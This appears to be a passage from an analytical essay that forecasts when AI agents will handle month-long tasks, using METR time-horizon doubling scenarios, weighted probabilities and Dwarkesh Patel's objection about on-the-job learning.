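| Each doubling takes four months | 5.75 | 23 | April 2028 |
| Each doubling takes seven months | 5.75 | 40 | September 2029 |
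| Seven months each, plus a one-time gain of two doublings from new hardware | 3.75 | 26 | July 2028 |

The four-month row fits the view that environments will keep producing gains at the recent pace. The last row fits the view that the recent pace came from a temporary RLVR boost and that the next large gain will come from a bigger base model. In the seven-month row, the boost ends and no large gain from a bigger model replaces it.

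Adding the hardware gain to the four-month trend as well would bring the date forward to August 2027, but it risks counting the same gains twice, because better hardware helped to produce that trend. Rubin racks are also likely to be slow to reach companies and lead to better agents, so July 2028 is near the early end of the dates the last row supports.

The starting value is uncertain. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra after the November update by Kinniment and colleagues appears to be a 50% horizon. If the model's 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of that, as it was for some earlier models, it was 4 to 10 hours in September. Doubling every four months from there, it would reach a working month between January and July 2028, so the newer figure hardly changes the date. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to reach a much higher estimate of 30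 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. If that is an 80% horizon, only about two doublings remain and the date falls in the summer of 2027.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far errors in the human completion times could distort METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the April 2028 date by only about two months. The check couldn't rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time more. The doubling time could also change in the future, even if it is well measured for the past.

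Counting doublings also assumes that each is about as hard as the last. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis this is roughly true above 30 minutes, so the plateau they found at shorter lengths doesn't affect this calculation. But the evidence is already limited at lengths far below 167 hours. METR's January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, even after METR had more than doubled the number of such tasks (METR, 2026).

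The kind of task matters more than any of these corrections. If the forecaster starts from Naam's 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI in October 2026, reaching tasks that take a working month requires 9.3 doublings. That would happen in November 2029 if each doubling takes four months, and in early 2032 if each takes seven. Switching from test tasks to real ones therefore delays the four-month forecast by 19 months, slightly more than switching from four-month to seven-month doublings does. Some of that delay arises only because METR uses people who are new to the code.

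### Weighting the dates

A forecaster who is unsure which row is right can give each one a weight, calculate the chance of reaching the target by a given date under each assumption, and take the weighted average of those chances. This is better than averaging the dates, because the average may fall in a period when no row makes reaching the target likely.

If the error in each row's date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of eight months, the chance of reaching a working month by December 2028 is 84% with four-month doublings, 12% with seven-month doublings, and 72% with seven-month doublings and the hardware gain. The table combines these probabilities under four sets of weights.

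| Four months | Seven months | Seven months plus hardware gain | Average wait | Chance by December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 30 months | 56% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 27 months | 67% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 28 months | 63% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 34 months | 39% |

Someone who sets aside a fifth for the slow case and divides the rest 3 to 1, as after the spike, gets the 60-20-20 weights. Reversing the odds between environments and hardware shifts 40 points of weight but lowers the chance by only four points, from 67% to 63%. Moving the same 40 points to the slow case lowers it by 28 points. So for this target, whether either input brings the next gains matters much more than which one does.

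That result depends on the size of the hardware gain. If new hardware brings one doubling instead of two, the last row of the earlier table moves from July 2028 to February 2029, and the forecaster who puts 60% on hardware should lower their forecast from 63% to 43%. Two doublings is an assumption, since nobody has measured the gain, so a believer in base models should work hardest on estimating it.

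The forecaster can handle the timing of the gain with conditional forecasts, estimating the chance of success if agents built on the new hardware arrive in time and if they don't. Suppose the chance of timely arrival is 60%. If the gain comes only after 2028, the chance of success is no better than the 12% in the seven-month branch. The hardware branch's overall chance therefore falls from 72% to 0.6 × 72% + 0.4 × 12%, or 48%. When news arrives about racks or data centres, the forecaster only has to change the 60%, not the judgement about what larger models will achieve.

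Statisticians call the general procedure Bayesian model averaging. Its main weakness is that the weights must add up to one even if every model on the list is wrong, so some weight should go to a possibility not on the list, such as AI systems speeding up their own development. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, 5.75 doublings take 18 months, which gives a date of November 2027. Moving 20 points of weight from the steady four-month row to this scenario adds about five points to the chance by the end of 2027 and about two to the chance by the end of 2028.

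Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so he would put far more than 20% on acceleration. The case for a probability that high is hard to check because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

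### Patel's objection

All these calculations assume that a month of work is just a longer version of an hour of work. Dwarkesh Patel doubts this because models can't yet learn a job while doing it. He argues that if they soon can, training them on each program in advance is pointless, and if they can't, AGI isn't close.

Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that they could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because a worker's value depends on not needing a separate training run for each small task, such as learning how one lab prepares its slides. Every job contains many such tasks, and they change from day to day.

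Patel (2025) had made the same complaint in June of that year, after spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to use language models for his podcast. The models could pick out clips or tidy a transcript about half as well as he wanted, but they never got better. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

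Some people reply that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Others reply that laboratories only need enough environments to build an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that nobody needs to teach a model PowerPoint to automate AI research, so the laboratories' purchases of training environments suggest that they expect models to keep learning badly.

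That last inference is weak. Customers will pay for PowerPoint skills this year, so a lab that expects models to learn on the job in 2028 still has a good reason to buy a training environment for office work in 2026.

Greenblatt, replying to the June essay, thought people and models differed only in degree. People learn at work largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is a kind of reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each attempt, but both are improving. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could learn from as few examples as the best people do, partly because developers can compensate with many environments and a lot of compute. He also thought that most useful tasks had a more immediate obstacle than the inability to learn. In software, agents failed at three-hour tasks mainly because they got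 confused.

Evidence from the newest models partly supports both views. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 is substantially better at controlling robots, even on tasks it never explicitly trained on. If the claim holds up, it counts somewhat against Patel, who used robotics as an example of a field where companies have to collect data in a thousand homes because they lack a humanlike learner. But it shows skills carrying over from training, which isn't the same as learning from experience after release. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Both Patel and those who think agents are still too error-prone would have predicted that result.

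How much probability to reserve for the objection depends on what is being forecast. A small reserve is enough for a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks, because they are largely self-contained and an agent could reach that horizon and still be a poor employee. To forecast whether an agent can do a month of an actual job, the forecaster must also estimate the chance that the work requires learning on the job and the chance that models acquire this ability in time.

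Suppose there is a 40% chance that the job requires the ability and a 25% chance that the ability arrives by December 2028. The 25% roughly fits Patel's even odds for 2032. The 67% from the weighted table then falls to 67% × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or 47%. Kokotajlo, also replying to the June essay, gave even odds for the end of 2028 because he expected automated coding to speed up the research. His figure would make the result 54%. Their disagreement about timing therefore changes the forecast by seven points, but keeping the 25% and raising the chance that the job requires the ability from 40% to 80% cuts the forecast from 47% to 27%.

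These figures are calculated as if the two questions were independent, although faster general progress would probably also bring learning sooner. They also start from a result for test tasks, which is optimistic for real work. The most useful evidence would come from Patel's example of an AI video editor. If a company used one for six months and its work improved as a person's would, without the developer building an environment for that company, most of the reserve could go back to the other branches.
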